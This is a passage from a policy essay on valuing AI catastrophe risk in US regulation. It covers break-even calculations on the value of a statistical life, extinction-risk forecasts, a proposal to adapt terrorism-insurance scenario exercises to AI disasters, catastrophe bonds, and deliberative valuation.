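- At a VSL of $10 million, the rule must avert $20 billion ÷ $10 million = 2,000 expected deaths a year.
- If the only danger were an event that killed all 340 million Americans, that would mean a cut in its yearly probability of 2,000 ÷ 340 million, or about 6 in a million.
- At a VSL of $3 million, roughly what some corrections for publication bias imply, the rule must avert about 6,700 expected deaths a year, a cut of about 20 in a million.

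These are cuts in the yearly risk, and the rule has to achieve them every year that it costs $20 billion.

The discount rate matters if the protection comes later than the spending. If each year's spending lowered the risk only ten years afterwards, the break-even risk reduction at a VSL of $10 million would be about 7 in a million at the withdrawn circular's 2% rate. At the rates in force, 3% and 7%, it would be about 8 and 12 in a million.

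Counting foreign lives would matter far more. If the same VSL applied to all 8 billion people, the cut in risk would need to be only about 0.25 in a million. Under the 2003 circular, an agency has to report those lives separately.

Whether 6 in a million is a lot depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The next table shows how much of the yearly risk the rule would have to remove under three estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, each spread evenly over the years.

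| Who made the estimate | Chance by 2100 | Yearly risk, per million | Share to remove, VSL of $10 million | Share to remove, VSL of $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist forecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 49 | 12% | 40% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 390 | 1.5% | 5% |
| US public, 2023 | 15% | 2,110 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Someone who accepts the AI experts' estimate needs the rule to remove only a small part of the risk, and probably would not care much whether the VSL was $3 million or $10 million. For someone who agrees with the generalists, a $20 billion rule has to be really effective. (If the danger is concentrated in the next decade or two, as many people in AI believe, the yearly risks for those years are higher and the shares are smaller.)

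The hard part is estimating the rule's effect. Suppose the companies it covers account for 70% of the risk, and it prevents one in ten of the disasters they would otherwise cause. It would then reduce total risk by 7%. That is a cut of about 27 in a million from the experts' starting risk, enough for the rule to pass at either VSL, but about 3 in a million from the generalists', too little to pass at either.

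The 70% and the one in ten are invented, and an agency would have little evidence for its own estimates. It might know how many developers the rule covers and how often a required test has caught a dangerous ability, but not how often a dangerous model passes the test or whether companies would move risky work to another country. A badly designed rule could even raise the risk, for instance by leading people to trust a test that doesn't work, and no choice of VSL would justify such a rule.

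The main question is therefore how much a rule reduces risk, rather than how much lives are worth. The two values of a statistical life (VSLs) differ by a factor of 3.3 and the two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of eight, but nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten how much risk a given AI rule would remove.

The break-even calculation also works for smaller disasters, which are easier to think about. Preventing the same 2,000 expected deaths a year would take a cut of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people. An official who can't imagine a risk reduction of 6 in a million may have a view on whether a rule against AI-assisted biological weapons could achieve a 0.2-point cut.

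An agency could abuse this method by claiming certainty that a rule it favors would prevent 2,000 expected deaths, or that a rule it opposes would not. This would be harder if each agency had to publish its estimates of the starting risk and the share of that risk the rule would remove. Officials tend to pay more attention to large claimed effects than to the evidence behind them, so the evidence should appear next to the estimate.

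### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

To estimate the numbers, an agency needs descriptions of disasters that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying the US government's approach to terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme that shares very large terrorism losses between insurers and the Treasury. Each year, the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario of an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate how much they would have to pay.

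One earlier scenario was a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, including the wind speed and the direction the dust would drift. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and hit a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The scenario gives the length of the cloud outage, and insurers estimate total losses and divide them into six categories. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 except for the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

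Carpenter and colleagues want the same exercise for AI disasters. They argue that the scenarios alone would suggest precautions, and that insurers would bring skill in estimating losses, which ordinary war games lack. They also expect underwriters to calm fears as often as they raise them, because a disaster that sounds terrifying may look less likely once someone has to work through its steps.

*Dark Speculation* gives the theory behind the proposal. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible disasters into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. An analyst who relies only on the past counts just the last group and so underestimates the total. Each round of scenario writing moves some disasters out of the unimagined group, and underwriters then estimate how likely and costly they are. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario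 writers independent of the underwriters, presumably so that the people who invented a disaster don't also judge how plausible it is.

The terrorism exercise does only half of this. Insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, not the chance that it will. In the simplest version of the model, the expected yearly loss is

expected loss = (disasters per year) × (average loss per disaster),

and the data call supplies only the second term. The worst loss that the essay mentions, from an attack on nuclear power plants, was over $240 billion. A $20 billion rule would pay for itself by preventing one such disaster every 12 years, but the exercise gives no idea whether one would otherwise happen every 12 years or every 12,000.

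Insurers also count what they would owe, which can be very different from what people would pay for safety. A life insurer owes the sum on the policy, and a million people killed in a catastrophe would not each be insured for $10 million. An agency would have to take the number of deaths from the scenario and value them itself.

The exercise also fails for extinction, the outcome that worries people most, because no insurer could pay a claim afterward. A vivid scenario that names a street corner and a wind direction can make a disaster seem more likely than it is, which should concern anyone who accepts the evidence on probability neglect.

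Catastrophe bonds might supply the missing probability for mid-sized disasters. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors in these bonds earn a high yield but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. If investors bought a bond that paid 2 percentage points more than a safe investment and stood to lose everything, they would presumably think the chance of the disaster was below about 2% a year. They would be betting their own money, which none of the forecasters above did to any great extent.

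Carpenter's proposal still seems worth trying. A year of the terrorism programme costs less than 0.04% of what the $20 billion rule would, and even rough estimates of deaths in ten AI disasters would be better than the single hypothetical extinction that most calculations use. The results would be most useful for disasters that kill thousands or millions, where break-even calculations need realistic numbers and the insurers have some relevant experience.

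### Give people time to think

If people invent their stated values on the spot, one remedy is to give them more time. In deliberative valuation, a small group of citizens hears from experts, asks questions and discusses the problem before anyone names an amount. This appeals to people who want the public to decide but accept that its first answers aren't reliable. It also comes closer to eliciting the informed preferences that Sunstein's argument requires.

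The evidence on scope is limited and not very encouraging. In a Scottish study of wild geese from about 2000, people who met twice, with a week in between to think and talk to their families, offered to pay much less than people interviewed once. The lower offers may be more realistic, but they don't show that anyone gave more attention to the number of geese.

In the 1990s a British team that included Michael Jones-Lee, who had led the bus survey, held group discussions about road safety before interviewing people individually. Their answers still depended only weakly on the size of the risk reduction.

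The team responded by no longer asking about tiny risks. They asked what people would pay to be quickly cured of a particular injury, and what chance of death they would accept in a treatment for the same injury. If someone would pay $1,000 for the cure and accept a risk of up to 1 in 5,000, the implied VSL is about $5 million. (The full method also adjusts for how people value money at different levels of wealth.) This approach could improve the VSL that an AI regulator uses, but it doesn't measure how people value humanity's survival.

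Deliberation has drawbacks that an ordinary survey doesn't. Whoever chooses the experts can shape the result, which would be a serious problem for AI because experts disagree so much about it. Group discussion sometimes leaves people with more extreme views than they started with. After two days of briefing, participants are no longer typical of the taxpayers who will pay, and those taxpayers may reject a value they would have accepted after the same briefing. An agency would need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act for any survey of the public, a process Robinson wants the government to ease.

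These groups may be better at choosing a principle than at setting a dollar value. Participants could compare two AI rules, one that cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 6 in a million and one that cuts it by 60 in a million, and see what each would cost them. They could then discuss whether the stronger rule is worth ten times as much, and whether saving humanity's future should count for more than saving the people now alive. If most agreed that the stronger rule is worth ten times as much, an agency would have some public authority for using a constant VSL on rules of that size. If most still disagreed after seeing the arithmetic, it would be much harder to call their answer a mistake.
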